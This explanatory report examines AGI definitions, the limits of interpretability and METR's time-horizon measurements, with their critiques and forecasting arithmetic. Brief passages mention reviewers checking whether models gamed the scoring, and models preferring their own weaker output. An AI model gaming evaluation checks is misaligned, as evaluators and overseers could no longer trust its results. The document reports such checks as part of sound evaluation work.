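# Is the path to AGI clear, and will people understand AI systems before those systems transform the world?

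## What is being claimed about AGI and about understanding

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for machines that rival the human brain and can do jobs that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001. Building AGI is now the stated goal of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several of their competitors.

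The claim that the path to AGI is clear often appears alongside the claim that people will understand such systems before the systems transform the world. Confidence in one tends to increase confidence in the other, but the two claims concern different things and need different evidence.

### Why the makers do not know how their models work

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because somebody added that feature. If the tip goes to the wrong driver, an engineer can look for the faulty line of code.

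Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are made differently. Developers choose the layout of a neural network, a very large amount of text and a training procedure. The network starts with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set to random values. It guesses what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network can summarise a contract or write a program. In later rounds of training, developers reward useful answers instead of accurate guesses, but the procedure still sets the weights.

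No one writes down how to do the task, and the companies are open about this. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes designing the rules of training "but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that a model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us", meaning the developers. Both companies sell these models and would presumably rather report the opposite.

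Developers can read every weight in a model, but the weights don't divide into parts that a person would recognise. Training rewards performance, not legibility to humans. Early researchers found some neurons that each responded to a single idea, such as a car or a wheel. Amodei writes that when Anthropic's researchers turned to language models, they found that most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers call this superposition, meaning that the network packs in more concepts than it has neurons, which lets it learn more.

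Amodei cites his co-founder Chris Olah, who often says that AI systems are grown more than built. A gardener chooses the species, the light and the trellis but can't predict where each branch will go. In a footnote, Amodei adds that people understand many things in principle but not in detail, such as economies and snowflakes. Developers know a model's architecture and training algorithm, and they can test what the finished model does, so it is too strong to say that nobody understands AI. But they mostly can't explain why a particular model gives a particular answer, and Amodei argues that this makes it hard to rule out behaviour they have not yet seen.

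### What would count as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, that includes a good deal of physical work, and what counts as AGI changes as the labour market does. The company has also used a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which VentureBeat (2025) quoted as its definition. A system could plausibly satisfy the looser wording while robots still lagged far behind electricians.

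Others define AGI by mental abilities, without reference to the economy. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure this. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. An AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take tests of all ten. Each faculty would get a separate score, so a high score in reasoning couldn't hide a low one in learning.

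*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives each system a single score, made up of ten components worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. These figures are more than a year old, and developers have since replaced both models. The results still show how uneven a system's abilities can be, and why a benchmark in one subject is weak evidence of generality.

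Definitions of AGI based on human ability often leave open which humans they mean. Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Under his proposed test for minimal AGI, a system must pass all the typical tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point. Hassabis has proposed a much harder test, which he calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Nearly every human would fail this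 test, so it corresponds to Legg's full AGI.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have more or less given up on the word. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), they keep "AGI" only as a vague label for a bundle of milestones and define each milestone separately. Two of these recur in the current debate:

- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do all of the research that goes into improving AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put it as a hiring decision: a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on the AI than employ the best researchers in the world without any AI.
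- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The working test is whether it could, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States.

SAR is the narrower of the two and may matter sooner. A system could qualify as a SAR while remaining poor at law or teaching, so it might fail every other definition above. The forecasters care about SAR because such a system could help build the TED-AI.

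Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. It is hard to see why full automation would take another 69 years once such machines existed, so much of the gap is probably due to the phrasing.

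### Three ways for a path to be clear

Someone who calls the path to AGI clear may mean that the direction, the method, or the date is known. These claims differ a lot in strength.

The most modest claim, and the best supported, is about direction: AI systems keep getting more capable and will go on doing so. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took between six and 18. All of these groups could have been right about the direction of progress and still wrong about its timing.

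A stronger claim, about method, is that developers already have every technique they need to build AGI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this claim in January 2025 in *Reflections*. "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", he wrote, adding that he meant AGI in its traditional sense (Altman, 2025). The essay gives no date for AGI, as VentureBeat noticed at the time, though many readers took the statement as an announcement that AGI was imminent. The only date nearby is for a smaller prediction, that AI agents might "join the workforce" during 2025. Near the top of the essay, Altman also writes that there is "still so much we don't know".

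Altman's statement carries some weight as evidence because he had seen unpublished research. But he gives no technical argument in the essay and doesn't specify which definition of AGI is the traditional one. He also mentions that OpenAI turned out to need far more capital than its founders had imagined, and having to raise that capital gives him a reason to sound sure.

How to reach AGI was still in dispute more than a year later. When a reporter for Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) asked the philosopher Raphaël Millière what AI systems still need, he called it "the trillion-dollar question" and named two candidates, continual learning (picking up new knowledge without losing the old) and learning from far fewer examples. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is scornful of most talk about the limits of current techniques, but he singled out the same two as plausible obstacles.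 On the other hand, the four drivers of progress that Todd identified in early 2025 (pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation while answering, and software that lets models act as agents) were all still working in October 2026. The known methods have improved AI more than most people expected, but only reaching AGI with them would settle whether they are enough.

Few careful forecasters claim to know when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a month-by-month scenario, but later added a note that they do not know exactly when AGI will be built. The year in the title was their single most likely one, and their median estimates were later. Their estimates are still changing. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds of a SAR before 2029, and by November he and his co-authors all thought it likely in 2027.

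### Why neither claim settles the other

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discusses both subjects in one essay. He calls progress in AI "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop". A few lines later he writes that people outside the field are rightly surprised and alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own creations work. By "inexorable" he means the direction of progress. He explicitly leaves open the order in which companies build things and how they release them, comparing the technology to a bus that people can steer but not stop.

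He doesn't predict or promise that understanding will arrive in time, either. He closes by saying that people "deserve to understand" these systems before the systems transform their lives, which is a claim about what should happen. He describes a race between interpretability (research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations) and the models' growing intelligence, and by his own estimates interpretability could well lose.

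Altman's position is similar. Fifteen months after declaring that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, he wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that as the technology advances its emergent behaviours "will become increasingly difficult to predict". These claims are compatible because people can know how to make something without understanding how it works, as a baker can follow a bread recipe without knowing any yeast biology.

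The two questions give four combinations, and each has an example:

| | People understand the system | People do not understand the system |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory clear | Computer chips in the heyday of Moore's law: engineers specified the circuits, and the industry planned new generations years ahead | Today's large language models, as Amodei describes them: capability keeps rising, and the makers cannot explain the mechanisms |
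| Trajectory unclear | Small "weight-sparse" language models: researchers can trace how they do simple tasks, but no one knows how to scale them up and keep them readable | Whatever a SAR would go on to build: forecasts run from superintelligence within months to a fizzle, and no one can inspect a system that does not exist yet |

OpenAI's researchers trained small weight-sparse models, forcing most of the weights to zero so that each neuron connects to only a few others and a person can follow the connections. People understand these models quite well, but the method has no obvious path to more advanced systems. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. In a post about the work, the researchers also call it unlikely that anyone will ever use the method to train the most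 advanced models directly.

A clear path to AGI doesn't guarantee understanding, partly because the people who define AGI deliberately leave out mechanism. Burnell and colleagues measure what a system can accomplish and stay neutral about how it does so. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) had already adopted the same approach as a principle. A system could pass every test they propose, and everyone could agree that AGI had arrived, without anyone being able to explain how the system works.

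People could also understand today's AI systems without knowing the path to AGI. Even with a complete explanation of today's best model, they would not know how many chips its successor will get, whether investors will pay for them, or whether an untried training method will work.

The two questions are connected in one way. If developers knew how a model reasons, they could say whether continual learning is a small extension of what it already does or something very different. Without that knowledge, confidence in the method rests on the inference that techniques that have worked so far will probably keep working. A record of success is decent evidence, and a longer record is better, but trends can break with little warning. So a lack of understanding somewhat weakens Altman's claim about method but doesn't affect the claim about direction.

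### Three dates to keep apart

The question "When will AGI come?" can refer to several events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that people who argue over timelines are often talking about different things, and separates the time until a system has some capability from the time until it affects the physical world. Adding understanding gives three dates to track: when a system with the stated capability exists, when people understand that system, and when the world is transformed, meaning that the economy and society change at least as much as they did in the Industrial Revolution.

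AGI, an understanding of AI systems, and the transformation of the world need not come in a fixed order. Transformation can lag capability by years because firms and governments take time to adopt new technology. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their AGI score does not directly predict automation or AI's spread through the economy. Broad effects on society can also come before AGI, as OpenAI's charter anticipates. Transformation has also come before understanding in the past. Steam engines were reshaping British industry decades before physicists worked out thermodynamics, although engineers of the time knew what every valve did.

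The date of understanding is the hardest to define, because it depends on which system is meant. The researchers who built the weight-sparse models hope to eventually produce a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Such a model would be a scientific landmark, but it would not by itself explain the models in use when it was finished.

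Read literally, the hope that people will understand AI in time sets a fairly generous deadline. Understanding can come after the capability as long as it comes before the transformation, and slow adoption would give researchers extra years. Altman's strategy of releasing systems step by step, so that society can learn to understand each level of capability, depends on having that time. But Mowshowitz lists another date, the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. If that point comes before the transformation is visible, the deadline for understanding is earlier than economic statistics would suggest.

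## How to measure the capability trend and test it against real work

A list of things that models can do this year but couldn't do last year is enough to show that AI is improving. Measuring how fast it improves requires a scale, and most benchmarks make a poor one. Nobody can say how much better 80% on one test is than 40% on a harder test, and once all new models score near the top of a test, it no longer distinguishes them.

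METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, got round this by grading tasks according to how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is probably now the most cited picture of AI progress. Nathan Witkin's critique in Transformer, *Against the METR graph*, quotes the AI Futures Project calling the test behind it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin adds that people who share the chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

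### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR first hires specialists in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks such as writing a function or training a classifier. They get the same instructions as the AI and are asked to finish as fast as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of a single very slow attempt. Every task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

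Next METR runs the model inside software that lets it use tools and type commands. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs at each task, about a thousand in all. A program marks each run pass or fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes in case the model gamed the scoring. The AI's working time doesn't affect the result. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, and an AI that can do the task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would.

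METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds and t is the time the task takes a human. METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The result is an S-shaped logistic curve plotted against the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two is the same distance along the axis as going from one hour to two.

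The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers. Setting p to 0.8 makes (t/h)^β equal to 1/4, so:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon METR had measured by March 2026, shows how far apart the 50% and 80% horizons can be. Its 50% horizon was almost exactly 12 hours, and its slope works out at about 0.6. One quarter to the power of 1/0.6 is about 0.1, so its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes. Even at that length, it could be expected to fail one job in five.

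A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length is more reliable on some of those tasks than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Running an agent again therefore helps less than it would if the agent had a 50% chance on every task.

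METR measures the trend by plotting the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fitting a straight line to the leading models. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the growth to be exponential. On the data up to March 2025, METR also tried linear growth and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date, and both fitted much worse than the exponential.

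### A faster trend, partly because the tasks changed

The first estimate, in March 2025, was that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* used 228 tasks instead of 170 and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon in that revision, at 5 hours 20 minutes. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives the current estimate of the doubling time, about 3.6 months. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on its new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

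Some of the apparent acceleration in doubling times, from seven months to four to 3.6, comes from changes in measurement. For the full period since 2019, the January revision left the doubling time unchanged at 196 days. Measured only from 2023, the old estimate was 165 days, which suggests that progress did speed up. The revision reduced that to 131 days, largely because the tasks changed. On the new set, two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their horizons while GPT-5 gained 55%, and lowering early points while raising late ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

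Similar caution applies to the November figure. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, slightly slower than the headline rate. The two readings come from different sets of tasks, so they needn't agree exactly. It seems safe to say that horizons have recently doubled about every four months, faster than the average since 2019.

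Extending the line from 27 hours to a work-month of about 167 hours, a 6.2-fold increase, takes 2.6 doublings. Extending it to a work-year of 2,000 hours, a 74-fold increase from 27 hours, takes 6.2 doublings.

| Target, at 50% success | Doublings from 27 hours | If each takes 3.6 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | About 9 months | About 18 months |
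| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | About 22 months | About 43 months |

The last column uses the long-run average, so it fairly shows what would happen if the recent speed-up faded. Both columns are for tasks that the AI would still fail half the time. If the newest models have a slope like that of Opus 4.6, their 80% horizon is about a tenth of their 50% horizon, or between two and three hours. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so the dates for 80% success would be about a year later at the fast rate and nearly two years later at the slow one.

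### How good the scale is

METR's estimates for individual models are very uncertain. It estimated a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. METR thinks the choice of tasks is the biggest source of this uncertainty. About 15% of the tasks are public, and when METR left those out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of AI research problems caused nearly all of the drop, including one that Opus 4.5 had never solved and Opus 4.6 solved every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR guesses that the model is just very good at this kind of problem. That explanation is reasonable, but the drop also shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate.

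The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, where they matter most. In the January set, 31 tasks were supposed to take people eight hours or more, but METR had successfully timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. When METR compared such estimates with real times on other tasks, 80% fell within a factor of four of the true length. Errors this large probably bias the top of the scale upwards, because overestimated tasks are more likely to be listed among the longest. Correcting for this might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a cut of 60%.

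The choice of curve also affects the measured horizon. A logistic curve assumes near-certain success on very easy tasks, but language models occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR tested this by refitting the curve for Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

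By spring 2026 METR was also running out of difficult tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, counted 19 software tasks in the set that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, she reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The harder tasks in the November update raise that limit, but timing people properly gets more expensive with each extension, and nobody is likely to time many engineers on a year-long task.

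Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined a more basic assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans is the same step up in difficulty for an AI. The two Berkeley statisticians replaced this assumption with a flexible curve and refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Tasks of about 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks of about two minutes, but METR's assumption held up well outside that range. A model's progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the next step, from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart.

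Their correction mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fell inside the flat stretch, and they say they don't dispute the exponential growth. They also found that a plain ability score, calculated without converting it into human time, follows METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR may have a good measure of ability on this kind of task, even if expressing it in minutes and hours is slightly misleading.

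The label matters more for the future. Researchers have observed the link between human time and AI difficulty only on tasks of up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no a priori reason for longer tasks to follow the same pattern. If month-long tasks turn out to be barely harder than week-long ones, horizons will jump without much gain in ability. If difficulty instead rises steeply over some range of task lengths, horizons will stall while models keep improving. Every row of the table above is beyond the observed range.

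*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), from the end of November, is more reassuring about the trend. METR treats its figure for how long each task takes a human as exact, and the check drops that assumption. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual variation between people raised or lowered horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

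The trend should be more reliable than the levels, because an error changes the slope only if it differs between short tasks and long ones. If METR's people all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be doubled, and the line on the chart would move up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and the real trend would be steeper than the published one.

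When extending the trend to predict a date, the doubling time matters much more than the best model's current horizon. The difference between a horizon of 12 hours and one of 27 is a factor of about 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which shifts the predicted date by about four months at the current pace. Assuming a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 delays the predicted date for a work-year horizon by 21 months.

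Gregory Lewis (2026) argues more radically, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, because a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in what the model can do, or the reverse. For some goals, such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative and a higher one merely a bonus. If so, benchmark data can't answer questions like "Is AI progress speeding up?" METR in effect replies by measuring in hours of skilled work, a unit that means something outside the test. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found shows that this reply only partly succeeds. The unit is also meaningful only if an hour on METR's tasks resembles an hour at work, which people can check.

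### Where the trend weakens

METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take a newcomer, such as a contractor who has never seen the project before. Somebody who knows the project would be faster, and METR has never said that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do a professional's working day. The tasks come from software, machine learning and security, and they have clean instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. METR found that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it.

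METR has seen similar exponential growth in other fields, with horizons at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The approach fails in a few areas. When METR tried it on video understanding, how long a task takes humans was a poor predictor of whether an AI could do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result for a broad range of labour-market tasks. A time horizon is hardly a meaningful number in those areas.

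Software is probably different partly because of how companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, and it works best where a computer can check success immediately, as with code and mathematics. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, where the answer may take a year to arrive and people may still disagree about it. METR's tasks need automatic scoring for practical reasons, so they come from the area where training is most effective.

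Kinniment and colleagues addressed this in November by adding tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises these results from MIT Technology Review's account. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of AI forecasts, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the outcome. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. The models' judgment lags behind, but so far they are still getting better at the tasks that are hard to score too.

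METR's evaluations of single models show the same split. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain. It relied partly on one optimisation task and partly on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and interview questions. As models become too capable for the tests to measure, evaluators depend more on the companies for evidence.

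### What happens on real work

In November 2026 two organisations published results from their own work. One of them, OpenAI, studied the research tasks that its staff give to AI agents. Its paper *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Success rates varied widely around the average. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded at 79% of tasks, and worst at writing complex inference code (the software that runs a finished model for its users), where they failed at 75%. Writing inference code is software engineering, the field in which METR's numbers look best. A long time horizon on tidy coding tasks evidently doesn't guarantee much inside a large company's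 own codebase.

Earlier, in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of a few hours, because a system that can do some tasks that take days may still fail many shorter ones. The announcement therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI can hand over a few days of work and expect the system to finish it.

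Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a smaller and stricter test. It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results against the standard it expects of an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

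An average of 82% without a single pass suggests that the models get most of a job right but leave something for a colleague to fix. This fits Epoch's report that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check itself would not have caught much. These tasks come from one small research group and can't represent all office work, but they include skills that METR's main tasks leave out, such as deciding which result is interesting.

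### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the companies' data. He thinks METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading about both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He doesn't blame METR or the AI Futures Project, which had to work without real-world data, but he argues that it is time to update now that OpenAI and Google have published some.

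Naam compares the horizons that the charts would lead people to expect at 80% success with the companies' internal results, taken from OpenAI's November report and Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. METR hasn't measured every model, so he fills the gaps by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. The expected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario gives ratios of 111 and 114.

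His largest gap is between the companies' internal horizons and the frontier, meaning the best models of any company. He puts the frontier on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. That makes the internal horizons about 12 minutes and nine minutes, which is surprisingly short for systems said to handle a day's work.

Much of the gap, however, comes from how the horizon was estimated. Naam's 26.7 hours is converted from benchmark scores and is meant to be an 80% horizon, but METR's November measurement for the best public models was almost the same at *50%* success. If success falls with task length as it does for Opus 4.6, the matching 80% horizon would be about 2 hours 40 minutes, which is 13 times OpenAI's 12 minutes instead of 133 times. The gap is similar at 50% success. Agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks have a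 50% horizon of between two and three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27.

So the horizon seems to be roughly ten times shorter on real work, at least at OpenAI. That is still a big reduction, and Naam is right that people who quote METR's numbers seldom adjust for it. Part of the gap may come from whose time is measured. METR times newcomers, while OpenAI's task lengths presumably refer to researchers who know their own projects, and the same job takes a newcomer longer.

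One of the three critics' objections Naam lists is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure to convert from. Epoch's own test gives this some support, since Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index but scored 17 points apart on real work. Dropping the index, as in the comparison with METR's direct measurement, shrinks the gap a lot but doesn't close it.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little of Anthropic's data because the company has released nothing as detailed. METR studied how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic, but Anthropic had METR black out what Naam considers the most compelling evidence, a decision he calls irresponsible. The objection is plausible because Anthropic's model led by 17 points in Epoch's test. But that model also failed to meet the employee standard on any task, so a lead of this size wouldn't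 vindicate the charts.

The third objection is that researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could do, perhaps because the data don't exist or the idea is wrong. METR removes broken tasks from its set, but a working company can't remove them from its requests. If a fifth of the requests at some length are impossible, even a perfect agent can't exceed 80% success at that length, and the 80% horizon will stay short however good the models become. Impossible tasks distort comparisons at 50% less, which is another reason to prefer the tenfold figure. We can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to the agents unless OpenAI reports how often its own researchers succeed at the same requests.

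Naam's claim about growth matters more than his claim about the current level. A constant tenfold discount is 3.3 doublings, so at METR's current pace real work would trail the chart by about a year. Even a 133-fold discount would mean a delay of only about two years. But if horizons on real work also grow more slowly, the delay gets longer every month and the chart is a poor guide to the future. Naam finds that at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the converted benchmark scores or *AI 2027* would predict.

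OpenAI's other figures are hard to reconcile with slow growth. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On a logistic curve through OpenAI's two October points (80% at 12 minutes, 46% at about three hours), that rise means the horizon grew about sixfold in seven months, with a doubling time of a little under three months. This calculation is rough and assumes that researchers kept handing over similar tasks as they got used to better agents, but the growth it implies is at least as fast as METR's trend.

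Both findings could be correct. Most of the improvement may have come in the spring, before Naam's comparison starts, or the agents may have got better at long tasks while still failing some short ones, which would raise the 50% horizon and leave the 80% horizon almost unchanged. Two companies have together published less than a year of such data, while METR's chart covers more than seven years of models. For now, there is good evidence that time horizons on real work are well below those on the chart, but little evidence that the gap is growing.

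## How to turn the trend into a date

METR's chart of time horizons doesn't mark a point as AGI, so a forecaster who wants a date has to choose a milestone, decide what time horizon corresponds to it, and make an assumption about whether progress will speed up along the way. Each choice can move the date by months or years.

### Milestone, threshold and acceleration

For most of 2026, the AI Futures Project used METR's horizons to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This is an easier milestone than SAR, because writing the code for an experiment is easier than deciding which experiment to run.

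The threshold is harder to set. Kokotajlo used to think that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that by April he had cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. METR's data doesn't determine either number. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know whether any finite horizon would be enough.

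The date depends on the threshold and on whether the doubling time stays constant. If the best public models have an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, they need 9.6 more doublings to reach a work-year of 2,000 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would get there in autumn 2029, and a threshold of three work-years would add about six months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, they would reach one work-year in autumn 2028 and three work-years only two months later. Even an infinite number of doublings would then take only 36 months in total, so the horizon would pass any threshold before the end of 2029. A 10% reduction per doubling therefore brings the one-work-year date forward by about a year, though it would be hard to detect in data as noisy as METR's.

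Partly for this reason, Lifland and colleagues came to prefer a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the excess over 1:

months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so these estimates put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

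This threshold is easier to defend, but the starting value is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's April survey of its own staff gave an average of 4. The formula gives May 2029 with a starting value of 1.2 and September 2027 with 4. In November, METR published a better measurement of how much AI was speeding up its own development.

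### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had at whether AI is accelerating AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the set-up. A small METR team, working the hours of roughly two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

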